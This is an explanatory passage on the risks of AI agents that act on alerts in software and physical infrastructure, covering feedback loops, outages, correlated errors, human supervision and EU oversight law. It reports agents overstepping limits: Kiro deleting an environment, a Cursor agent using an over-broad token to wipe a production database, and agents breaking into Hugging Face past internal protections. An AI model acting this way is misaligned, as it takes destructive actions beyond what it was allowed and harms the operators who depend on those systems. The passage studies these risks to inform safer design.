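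Even an accurate note needs an expiry date or a way to withdraw it. The note about gauge 14, for example, becomes wrong the day a contractor recalibrates the gauge. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which, once facts had reversed, agents that only added to their memory did worse than agents with no memory.

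## Feedback loops, speed and spreading failures

One run can also affect the next through the equipment itself, even if the runs share no memory. When the water agent closes a valve in the north district, pressure also changes in the neighbouring districts, and a gauge there may fall below 3.0 bar and start another run. An engineer who had just closed the valve would expect that second alarm, but the trigger only compares a reading with a threshold, so the agent investigates a pressure drop that it caused.

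A feedback loop forms when an agent acts on a reading and its action changes the next reading. A thermostat is a harmless example. Loops cause trouble when the agent acts again before the effect of its last action shows in the readings, or when two systems control the same thing.

### Repeating an action before its effect shows

Suppose an online shop runs on 40 servers and needs 50 (these numbers are illustrative too). An agent checks response times every minute and adds 10 servers whenever they are slow. New servers take five minutes to start up, take over traffic and affect response times.

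| Minute | Extra servers already ordered | Servers in use | Response time | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | Slow | Adds 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | Slow | Adds 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | Slow | Adds 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | Slow | Adds 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | Slow | Adds 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | Normal | None |
| 9 | 50 | 90 | Normal | None |

The shop needed 10 more servers and got 50. The first order was correct, and the other four responded to a problem that the first had already solved. Event identifiers, which catch duplicate deliveries of one event, don't help here because each reading is new and accurate. If the delay is a whole number of check intervals, the excess is

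step × (delay / interval − 1) = 10 × (5 / 1 − 1) = 40 servers.

A faster agent does worse. If it checked every 30 seconds, it would order 100 servers.

Having too many servers only wastes money, but an agent that also removes servers can leave the shop with too few. Suppose it removes 10 a minute when more than 50 are in use, and removals also take five minutes to show. It then keeps removing servers long after it should have stopped. The number in use falls from 90 to 10 and climbs back to 90 every 18 minutes, although demand never changes. At the lowest point of this oscillation, the shop has a fifth of the servers it needs.

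A waiting period prevents both problems. After each order, the software blocks further changes for five minutes. At minute 5 the agent sees 50 servers in use and a normal response time, so it stops ordering. The wait should be slightly longer than the delay, because if the servers started working just after the check, the agent would order more.

The wait delays the response when the shop really needs 90 servers. With the wait, the agent orders 10 servers each at minutes 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and the last batch starts working at minute 25. Without it, 90 servers are working at minute 9, but the agent has by then ordered 40 too many. The wait adds 16 minutes of slow service, during which overloaded servers may fail.

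It's better to count servers that are already on order. An agent that has 40 servers in use and estimates that it needs 90 can order 50 immediately, then order nothing a minute later because the pending 50 bring the total to 90. All of them are working by minute 5. This method depends on the estimate, which a language model may be better at making because it can read that a sale began at noon, or that the real cause is a slow database, which extra servers won't fix. If each run starts in a fresh session, the software has to list pending orders in the agent's input.

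### Two systems that undo each other's work

Suppose the water utility also has an agent that saves energy. The water agent detects low pressure and raises pump speed to 90 percent. The energy agent detects high power use and lowers pump speed to 70 percent. Each run is logged as a successful repair, but the pumps change speed all night. A waiting period slows this cycle but doesn't end it, because the agents' goals conflict. The utility has to decide which goal comes first and have one controller apply that decision to requests from both agents.

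The other party can also be a person. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some companies to let agents respond first to software faults, with permission to make repairs. He worries that agents will face a fault too complex for them and make it worse with failed repairs before any engineer joins in. The engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done, and might have to work against agents that kept attempting repairs. This is a forecast, but older automation has already failed in similar ways.

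### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost over $460 million because its software repeated an action without receiving confirmation that the action had worked. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the failure. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. One of its functions, Power Peg, had used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere and didn't retest the function. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code, which reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody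 checked the installation.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began to process customer orders with the old code and continually sent out smaller orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but that information never reached the router.

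While staff searched for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion short.

The most important missing safeguard was an automatic stop. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but nothing linked that limit to the software that sent orders. At a steady rate, the unwanted positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second. Knight's monitoring tool depended on a person watching it, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing orders leaving the router with those entering it, and for lacking clear guidance on when to disconnect a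 faulty system. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first case under its market access rule.

### AWS, 19 and 20 October 2025

The AWS outage began when two copies of the same automation interfered with each other. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that maintains DNS records for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. DNS translates names into the network addresses of computers. One program, the Planner, regularly wrote new plans for which addresses to list. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans, so that updates would continue if one copy failed.

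Before applying a plan, each Enactor checked once that its plan was newer than the one in force. On 19 October one Enactor passed this check and was then unusually delayed. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them. The first Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor had started its routine clean-up, which deleted plans many versions out of date, including the one now in force. This left DynamoDB's main address in the region pointing to no computer, and the software couldn't repair the record.

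| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 12:38 am | Engineers identify the DNS fault |
| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring the addresses, but new virtual servers still can't start |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the system that manages physical servers |
| 5:28 am | New servers begin to start again, but a backlog delays their network connections |
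| 6:52 am | Monitoring detects health checks that alternate between pass and fail |
| 9:36 am | Engineers turn off automatic removal of servers that fail health checks |
| 2:20 pm | The outage ends |

The original fault lasted about two and a half hours, and its consequences lasted another twelve. Many of these consequences were feedback loops. The system that manages physical servers had to renew its claim on each of them, but there were so many that claims expired before it had finished. Each expiry added more work to the queue, until the system made no progress. Later, other software put new servers into service before their network connections were ready. These servers failed their health checks, dropped out, passed the next check and came back. As in the shop, a delay caused this oscillation. A waiting period set for an ordinary day wouldn't have prevented it, because the delay had grown.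 Waiting for confirmation that each server was reachable would have been safer.

Amazon's account does not give the financial loss, but InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage affected most services in AWS's most popular region. The Enactor needed a check at the moment of writing, because its only check was out of date by the time it acted. Blocking the clean-up routine from deleting the plan in use would also have kept the addresses in place. AWS turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic over servers, can remove when health checks fail.

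A year later, on 12 November 2026, a hidden software defect made some of the gateway servers for Microsoft 365 unresponsive, and automation spread the fault. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the defect appeared only when reduced capacity, redirected traffic from Teams and the North American daily peak coincided. The system sent the failed servers' traffic to those still working, which is right if a few servers fail but harmful if extra load causes the failures. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that over 80 percent of the gateway's servers were unresponsive in less than two hours, and that waiting traffic overwhelmed servers again as they returned. Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*.

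### What carries over to language models

Knight's router and AWS's DNS software did not use language models, but the lessons about controlling and repairing them also apply to agents that do. A limit must be able to block a command, a check must happen when the command takes effect, and an attempted repair can make things worse. A valve controller can enforce a limit whether its commands come from a fixed program or a model.

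AI agents can match the speed of Knight's trading software only in some cases. Knight's software made about 1,500 trades a second, while an agent that reasons before each tool call takes seconds or minutes per action. But the agent can write and start a script that runs as fast as Knight's software did, or delete thousands of records with one call.

Similar fixes would not work for a language model's errors. Knight could have found its fault by retesting a function, and AWS could correct the order in which two programs acted. A language model's wrong judgement does not come from a single faulty line of code, and it may not recur when an engineer replays the alert. However, a model might have read those 97 emails and connected them with the strange trades, which Knight's router could not do.

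Limits may also be less effective against an agent. Knight's router could not look for another route if something blocked its orders. Hochstein concludes that agents can pursue a goal in ways their operators would never expect, citing the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and used previously unknown security flaws to get past internal protections. A limit on one tool is therefore weak if the agent can reach the same equipment through another tool.

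### Outages that involved AI agents

The best-known case at a large company is the December 2025 interruption of AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage. According to Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault*, which summarises that report, engineers had asked Kiro to fix a minor bug. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* adds that, according to the newspaper, Kiro itself chose the harmful action, which was to "delete and re-create the environment".

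Amazon rejects the account and blames user error, specifically a role with misconfigured permissions. It argues that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It also calls the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". The Decoder quotes Amazon as calling the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence". Both explanations could be true, since excessive permissions explain why a deletion was possible and the agent's choice would explain why one happened. Amazon's published statement doesn't describe what Kiro did, but it lists mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use, among the safeguards added afterwards.

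The other prominent case is PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that on 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. The agent had been working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with credentials. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that it then used an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but had much wider permissions. The call went through without a confirmation step, and it also deleted the backups because they were on the same storage volume.

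IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports an outage of more than 30 hours and mentions commentators who think user error can't be ruled out. Most of the details come from the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent's widely quoted "confession" is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The excessive permissions and misplaced backups are better established, and either could have turned a human mistake into a disaster.

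A larger group of outages in November 2026 was less directly connected to AI. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked failures at several large banks and the National Security Agency to badly installed security patches. AI models had found software flaws faster than staff could test the repairs. As far as is known, people applied these patches, so the cases show what happens when detection speeds up but testing doesn't, rather than what happens when agents act alone.

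No widely reported outage from 2025 or 2026 appears to have started with an AI agent triggered by an alert or a schedule. The compromise at Cline involved a signal-triggered agent, but the harm was an unauthorised software release. The lack of reported outages is weak evidence of safety, since companies rarely publish small failures and many signal-triggered agents can do little besides read data. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms in Kiro's own service, where 96.9 percent of its tool calls only read data. In the opening example, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent had a diagnosis ready in under 14 minutes, and an engineer decided what to do.

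Other teams keep to the same division. In TechTarget's *Datadog shops*, an engineer at the video game publisher Krafton says AI still makes wrong judgements during incidents, so letting it take critical actions that are hard to reverse is too risky. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less for agents that change systems on their own.

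### Many agents, one mistake

Suppose 100 water utilities use agents built on the same model, and a faulty update to a popular gauge sends all of them the same misleading reading. Each agent has a 2 percent chance of closing the wrong valve (again illustrative). If their errors are independent, about two utilities close the wrong valve, and the chance of ten or more doing so is about 1 in 30,000. If the agents always make the same choice, there is a 2 percent chance that all 100 close the wrong valve and a 98 percent chance that none do. The average is two in both cases, but repair crews and spare parts sufficient for two failures are not enough for 100.

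The spread depends on the correlation ρ between any two agents' errors. For *n* agents that each err with probability *p*, the variance of the number of errors is

*np*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With 100 agents, a correlation of only 0.2 makes the variance about 21 times as large as it would be with independent errors.

Real correlations are hard to estimate. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models that shared a developer or architecture made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A utility that adds a second company's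 model as a check may therefore catch fewer errors than it expects.

That study used test questions and a résumé-screening task, so its results may not apply to alarms and valves. The evidence on agents is mixed. The models in *HALO* tended to err in the same direction, by acting too early or doing too much. But the models in Shah's test differed widely in how often they issued planted commands, so the choice of model can matter a lot against a particular attack. Neither study measured whether copies of one agent, each with its own instructions and history, fail on the same event.

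Agents can also cause harm together when none of them has made a mistake. If a data centre slows down, it is sensible for an agent to move its customer's traffic to the next one. If a thousand customers' agents do so in the same minute, they may overload the second data centre, much as Microsoft's redirected traffic overloaded its remaining servers. A random delay before each agent acts would spread out the moves, and agents that act later could first check the second data centre's load. As with the waiting period in the shop, some customers would then have slow service for longer.

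## What human supervisors can and cannot catch

Most of the safeguards described so far rely on a person. The engineer approves the valve closure, stops an agent that keeps ordering servers, or reads the proposed notes in the morning. These three jobs prevent different kinds of harm.

| Form of supervision | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The action itself, if the person judges it correctly | Damage that builds up while the request waits |
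| Monitoring with power to interrupt | Later actions in the run, and harm that develops slowly | An action that does irreversible harm at once |
| Review afterwards | The same mistake in later runs | Harm that is already permanent |

Only approval can stop the first wrong valve closure. (Chase's "review" pattern is a form of approval.) But an approver sees one request at a time. Closing either valve 14 or valve 15 alone may be harmless, while closing both cuts off the hospital. Someone who watches the whole run has a better chance of noticing that. Review afterwards can't prevent the cutoff, but it can show that six wrong closures in a month all began with the same faulty gauge.

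### Is there enough time?

A supervisor who watches and interrupts can prevent a harm only if

*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible.*

Suppose the water agent mistakes a pressure drop for a burst main and closes a valve at 3 a.m., while a fire crew is using a hydrant downstream of the valve. The fire engine's own tank holds 1,800 litres and the hose uses 180 litres a minute, so the crew has 10 minutes of water left (all numbers are illustrative). The engineer's phone wakes her after 3 minutes. She needs 5 minutes to log in and work out that a hydrant caused the drop, 1 minute to decide, and 2 minutes to reopen the valve. The valve reopens after 11 minutes, one minute after the crew runs out of water, even though the engineer made no mistake.

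If the agent had needed her approval, the valve would have stayed open and the crew would have kept its water. But requiring approval would also delay the response to a real burst.

If the message to her phone had mentioned the hydrant and the fire service's call, she might have understood the situation in 2 minutes instead of 5, reducing the total to 8 minutes. Requiring a second engineer to agree would increase the total.

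The engineer may respond in 8 minutes on average but still take more than 10 minutes one night in five, and supervision fails on those nights. The utility should use her slow responses for the test, ideally ones it has measured in unannounced drills. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS within three seconds shows the danger of basing a design on an optimistic figure.

### How many requests can one person judge?

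Suppose the agent sends the engineer 300 approval requests in an eight-hour shift. She has 96 seconds for each if she takes no breaks and does no other work. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can check only 96 of the requests. She must either leave the other 204 waiting or click through them without checking.

Even 96 seconds is optimistic, because requests don't arrive evenly. Say she needs 80 seconds on average, which keeps her busy for 83 percent of the shift. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and widely varying checking times, the average wait before she starts on a request is

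80 × 0.83 / (1 − 0.83) ≈ 400 seconds.

Almost seven minutes of the time test are gone before she has read a word.

Control rooms have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Two widely used guides are publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body based in Britain, and standard 18.2 of the International Society of Automation (ISA). Both list about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as an acceptable long-run average. ISA-18.2 gives about two every ten minutes as the most an operator can manage. EEMUA 191 classes more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable.

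One alarm every ten minutes adds up to 48 in an eight-hour shift, and two every ten minutes, the manageable maximum, add up to 96. The 300 requests are about three times that maximum. If each of the 200 daily runs in the earlier example ended in one request, a shift would bring about 67, which is manageable on average but not if half of them arrive during one storm. These rules of thumb are for alarms, and an approval request may take longer to judge because the engineer has to assess both the event and the agent's reasoning.

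Without such limits, supervisors can receive more alerts than they can check, as happens in computer security. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that large organisations face more than 3,000 security alerts a day, or about one every 29 seconds. Two-thirds of security teams can't keep up, and many organisations never investigate nearly half of their alerts.

### What automation does to its supervisors

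Passing both tests means only that the engineer could catch the error. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the engineer may still miss it. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. These include watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to monitoring an automated process. She cited experiments in which even motivated people couldn't keep an effective watch for much more than half an hour when very little happened. Taking over requires practised skill and up-to-date knowledge of the process, and an operator who has only been watching loses both. The operator also has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when the process is hardest to control. Bainbridge added that the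 most reliable automation may require the most investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

Later experiments measured one part of the problem, *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output over other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students do a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended actions. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. Students followed the aid's wrong recommendations about 65 percent of the time, even though reliable gauges in front of them contradicted it. Students aren't trained operators, but professional pilots made both kinds of error in related experiments.

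The evidence on loss of skill is more mixed. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually took away the automation. The pilots' skill at handling the controls had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. An engineer might likewise remember how to operate a valve but no longer know which streets it supplies.

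Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during bowel examinations. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations before the AI was introduced, but in 22.4 percent of those done without it afterwards. Because the study was not randomised, a change in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

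### How people supervise AI agents

The largest experiment on approving an agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company replaced most approval requests in its coding agent with an automatic check. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work without knowing what the study was measuring, and partway through each session the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused the command, while the automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

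Using the testers and the automatic check together would have helped very little. The check let 116 commands through, and the testers refused 6 of those, so the two together would have stopped 89.6 percent of the commands, compared with 89.0 percent for the check alone. The testers caught 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed, so their errors overlapped.

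The testers worked in a test environment with no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant requests wear people out but points out that the automatic check still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about prompt injection.

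Data from ordinary use support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of requests to carry out an action, which isn't alarming in itself because most requests are probably harmless. But 62 percent of users have at some point switched off the requests or set the software to run shell commands without approval. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. A model graded the sessions, and users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the tasks may have differed.

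In its earlier study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 73 percent of its customers' tool calls had some human involvement. The true share is probably lower, because the model that made the estimate sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Involvement fell from 87 percent of calls for the simplest tasks to 67 percent for the most complex ones. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible.

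Anthropic concludes that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action, and that what matters is whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. For signal-triggered agents, the data support the first claim better than the second. The users who switched from approving actions to interrupting them were sitting at a computer, in sessions they had started themselves. They also worked mostly on software, which, as Anthropic notes, people can test before releasing. No one can test beforehand how a valve closure will affect the north district's residents.

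### Running the system by hand

If an infrastructure operator stops an agent that controls its pumps, it still has to keep the pumps running. An operator that can't do this without its automation will hesitate to switch it off.

The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, covers a November 2026 report by an industry coalition for OT security. The coalition cites a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The figure is third-hand and reported here without the survey's date, sample or exact question. The word "fully" may also exclude many organisations that could keep up a reduced service.

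Other SANS surveys asked whether operators can run by hand at all, which is an easier standard to meet. In a survey of water and wastewater professionals, 61 percent of facilities had tested and confirmed manual operation without their usual control systems. The other 39 percent couldn't do it or weren't sure. In an earlier survey across industries, 56 percent had a documented plan for reduced or manual operation and had practised it.

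Whether 48 hours is enough depends on how long repairs take. According to the SANS Institute's *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025), organisations contained 60 percent of cybersecurity incidents within 48 hours, but nearly 20 percent took over a month to fix fully. Only 40 percent of incidents disrupted operations, so not all would have required manual operation. An agent that misbehaves without an attacker should be quicker to remove than an intruder, if the older controllers still work without it.

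### What Article 14 requires

In the European Union, human oversight will become a legal duty for some of these systems. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, usually the companies that develop the systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

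- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article doesn't require a person to approve each action, although two people must confirm certain biometric identifications. It also doesn't limit response times or the number of requests per person. An agent could therefore have a stop button and an alert, well-informed supervisor who still intervenes a minute too late.

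Whether the water agent falls under Article 14 depends on its purpose. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists AI systems intended as "safety components" in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. An agent that closes valves to prevent flooding probably qualifies. An agent that only saves energy has no safety function under the amended rules, but it might still qualify if its failure could leave a hospital without water. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines, calls the category narrow because a system must meet several conditions at once.

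Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't change a system's classification, so a utility can't avoid the high-risk category by having a person approve its agent's actions. The draft guidelines also count linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system. A utility that builds its own agent for a high-risk purpose can become a provider, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), and may take on more duties than it expects. Otherwise the utility is a deployer, which has to assign competent people to oversee the system.

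The 2026 amendments postponed these duties for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market or in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which could matter for a city-owned utility.

It is still unclear how anyone will check that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) refers to technical standards still in development. By May 2026, according to Data Protection Report, three draft standards for the Act had reached public consultation, covering risk management, cybersecurity and quality management.

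### Designs that improve supervision

Article 14 calls for supervisors to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone is a weak remedy, and changing the supervisor's task seems to work better. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, criticises the belief that having a person review an AI system's output is enough to deal with the risk.

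One change is to ask supervisors fewer, larger questions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its requests for single actions. Users may reject a plan just because they don't like it, so this shows that people engage more with plans, not that they catch more dangerous ones. For the water agent, a plan might read "close valves 14 and 15, which cuts off 220 homes and the hospital's north entrance main". An engineer can make a decision about that plan, but she might have approved each valve closure without much thought if asked about them separately.

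Another approach is to make people form a judgement before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 participants who made decisions with an AI adviser. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than participants who were just given the advice with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, which may be why products rarely use them. The engineer could see the pressure and flow readings first, and the agent's diagnosis only after she has entered her own. This takes longer, so it suits requests that can wait.

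Occasional failures keep people alert. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do several simulated flight tasks at once while automation monitored the engines for them. People detected about a third of the automation's failures when it was equally reliable throughout, and about four-fifths when its reliability varied. The utility can keep its engineer alert without making its water agent less reliable, by mixing harmless test requests with the real ones and counting how many the engineer catches. The count would also give the utility a detection rate, which few operators of agents seem to have measured.

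An automatic check can handle routine requests, as in Claude Code, and leave the engineer only a few. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The testers did poorly on commands that the check had missed, which suggests that the engineer shouldn't just repeat the check with the same information. She is more useful where she knows something the check doesn't, such as that a contractor replaced the gauge on Tuesday.

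Practice helps with both of Bainbridge's problems. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), people who briefly took back a task from the automation were better at detecting its failures afterwards. The utility could have its engineers run the north district by hand for one shift a month, with the agent switched off. The engineers would keep their knowledge of the network up to date, and the utility would learn, before an emergency, how long it can manage without the agent.

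## AI acting on sensor data in physical infrastructure

The water agent would join a system that engineers have been automating layer by layer for decades. The harm an AI can do in such a system depends largely on the layer it acts from.

### The layers of an industrial plant

The lowest layer consists of sensors, which measure pressure, flow or temperature, and actuators, such as valves and pump motors. Above them are controllers, which read the sensors and adjust the actuators, often many times a second. A controller usually works toward a target value called a *setpoint*. For example, a controller with a setpoint of 4.2 bar speeds up a pump when pressure falls below 4.2 and slows it down when pressure rises above that. Operators use supervisory software to watch the plant, change setpoints and receive alarms. Other software stores past measurements and plans maintenance for the whole site,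 and the company's office network is at the top. Engineers number these layers from 0 to 5 in a scheme called the Purdue model.

Many hazardous plants also have a separate safety system with its own sensors, logic and valves. Its only function is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Simpler protections called interlocks block an action unless certain conditions hold, for example by keeping a pump from starting while its outlet valve is closed.

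As an illustration, suppose the ordinary controls let pressure become dangerous once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond to one such event in a hundred. If the two failures are independent, an accident happens once in 1,000 years on average. An AI that doubles the number of dangerous events shortens this to 500 years, even if it never changes the safety system. If the AI can also change the safety system's limits, a single error could both make the pressure dangerous and stop the safety system from responding, and the interval could fall toward ten years. Attackers have also tried to disable safety systems. The Triton malware, discovered at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, targeted the plant's safety controllers.

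| Where the AI sits | What it might do at the utility | What an error puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| In a sensor | Correct a drifting pressure reading | Every layer above receives the wrong value |
| In a controller | Set pump speed directly | Equipment may suffer damage within seconds unless an interlock or the safety system prevents it |
| In supervisory software | Change a district's pressure setpoint | Controllers reject values outside their limits, but a wrong value within the limits affects the whole district |
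| On the office network | Recommend repairs or night-time settings | Staff may follow bad advice, and plant data may leak |
| In the safety system | Decide when to shut down | No automatic protection remains behind it |

The water agent works at the supervisory layer, so its commands pass through the existing controllers before reaching the pumps. This protects the pumps better than it protects customers. The controllers would accept a command to close the wrong valve, which could cut off customers' water, because closed is a normal position for every valve.

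### Cooling data centres and office buildings

Google was an early user of AI in physical infrastructure. Its software first recommended cooling settings to data centre staff, who decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this cut the energy used for cooling by around 40 percent. But staff found applying the recommendations by hand too much work and asked whether the software could do it.

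*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that followed. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded settings that broke a safety constraint or whose effects it couldn't predict confidently. It sent the best remaining settings to the data centre, where a local control system checked them against its own constraints before applying them. If the AI violated a constraint, the system automatically switched to a neutral state. Staff could also return to the older rules at any time.

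Cooling efficiency at Google's data centres was 12 percent better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30 percent better nine months later. Google had kept the AI within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. Because the baseline is historical, other changes at the data centres could account for part of the gain.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) compared a program called BCOOLER with a conventional controller from the equipment company Trane. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from a numerical score which actions work best, and BCOOLER's score was based on energy use. The two controllers ran the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic, alternating daily for three months at each site. The researchers left out the first two hours after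 each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The plants used about 9 percent less energy under BCOOLER at one site and 13 percent less at the other, even though Trane's controller had been specially tuned beforehand.

BCOOLER read 50 measurements every five minutes and chose 12 settings, including which machines to switch on. It had to obey 59 constraints on the settings themselves and 24 on their consequences, such as water temperature. It could check the first kind directly but had to predict the second. For each of up to 100,000 candidate actions, several neural networks made a prediction, which gave an average μ and a spread σ. With an upper limit *u* and a caution factor α, the program kept an action only if

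μ + ασ ≤ *u*.

The more the networks disagreed, the larger σ became and the more likely the program was to discard the action. The program usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, again adjusted for uncertainty, and occasionally tried a less certain one to learn from it. The building's control system could still alter a command it classified as unsafe. BCOOLER and Trane's controller both broke the 24 predicted limits at times, about equally often.

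This caution fails if all the networks make the same mistake, as they did at first. The old controller had nearly always used the same settings, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the measurements, often without using the settings. Their predictions fitted the historical data well but were useless for choosing settings. The researchers found the problem by changing one setting at a time, for example moving the chilled-water temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as an engineer would expect.

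Sensors also drifted, and their readings jumped when someone recalibrated them. BCOOLER learned to compensate for some of these changes. Daily retraining on the latest data helped it adapt, but also meant that the program in use differed slightly from the version engineers had checked a few days earlier.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this work as two field experiments rather than as evidence of a broad, lasting rollout. Experimenting on a cooling plant is also relatively safe, because a building warms slowly and its managers can tolerate small, brief violations of some limits.

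### From a 35-day trial to permanent use

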